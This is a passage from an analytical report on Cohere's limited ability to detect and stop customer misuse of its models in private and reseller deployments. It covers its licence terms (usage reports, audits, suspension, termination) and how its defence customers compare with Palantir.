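Cohere has much less control over a private deployment because it has no remote access. In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) said it monitors for misuse where it has "direct visibility". Customers who run the models privately are responsible for their own monitoring, so an organisation that breaks the rules may be the only one able to notice. Cohere also has less direct control when it sells through another company's marketplace, because that company hosts and manages the model, under terms that Cohere (2026) updated in July.

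Cohere keeps some legal powers over private deployments. Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, dated 20 July 2026, covers customers who obtain its products through a reseller and run them on their own systems. Palantir's customers could be in this position if Palantir resold Cohere's models. The agreement gives Cohere several ways to detect and respond to a breach:

1. The customer sends Cohere a usage report, which need not include confidential information from its prompts or the model's answers.
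2. Cohere, the reseller or an independent auditor may inspect the customer's use on ten days' written notice.
3. If Cohere finds a breach of the rules on use, it may suspend the customer's access or require the reseller to do so.
4. Cohere may end the licence if the customer does not correct a serious breach within 14 days of being told about it.
5. The customer must then delete the software within five days and, if Cohere asks, certify that it has done so.

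These powers are of little use unless Cohere has reason to suspect a breach. Suppose a navy licenses a model to summarize repair records, and an officer starts using it to rank targets. The usage report might show heavier use but not the prompts themselves. An auditor might find the prompts if the navy had kept them and allowed the auditor onto a classified network. Cohere may be able to supply people with the right clearance, since in 2025 it advertised public sector jobs for Canadian citizens, ideally with top-secret clearance.

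Suspending access would be difficult too. Gomez has said that Cohere cannot cut off a model that runs in a customer's own data centre. The licence lets Cohere build in "measures designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use", but doesn't specify them. An intelligence agency would probably negotiate its own contract, and might not accept inspections.

The licence protects Cohere better against lawsuits than against misuse. If a third party brings a claim against Cohere because a customer's use of the product resulted in death or injury, the customer must cover Cohere's losses.

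Other AI developers have also disclosed little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers in a 2023 study published usage rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

### How different are these customers from Palantir?

Most published criticism of Cohere's supposed partnership concerned Palantir itself, and less of it addressed Cohere's other defence work. BetaKit came closest to a broader objection when it predicted that companies presenting themselves as leaders in Canadian sovereign AI would continue to face scrutiny over their foreign partners.

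But someone who opposes Palantir because its software helps armed forces find and kill people has reason to oppose AI for submarines and surveillance aircraft too. CSE has disclosed even less about its contract with Cohere than the defence department has about its contracts with Palantir. A critic could reasonably conclude that Cohere distanced itself from an unpopular company while seeking much the same kind of business.

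Cohere argues that democracies need strong defences and that its technology can help. Zhang attended a June 2025 announcement of new federal money for digital technology and cyber defence, including $370 million for CSE. He told Hemmadi that he welcomed Ottawa's "commitment to a strong national defence" and that AI should be "a key piece of this strategy". In October 2026 he said that the Thales project would keep navy personnel "firmly in control". Canada has to maintain its ships whatever software it uses, and scheduling repairs is very different from deciding to use force.

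A pacifist who objects to helping any military would see little difference between Cohere's customers and Palantir. Someone angered mainly by deportations would see a large difference, because none of Cohere's known defence deals involves immigration enforcement. For someone worried about American control of Canadian defence technology, it helps that most of Cohere's defence partners are Canadian or European, though Second Front gives the company a route into the US military market.
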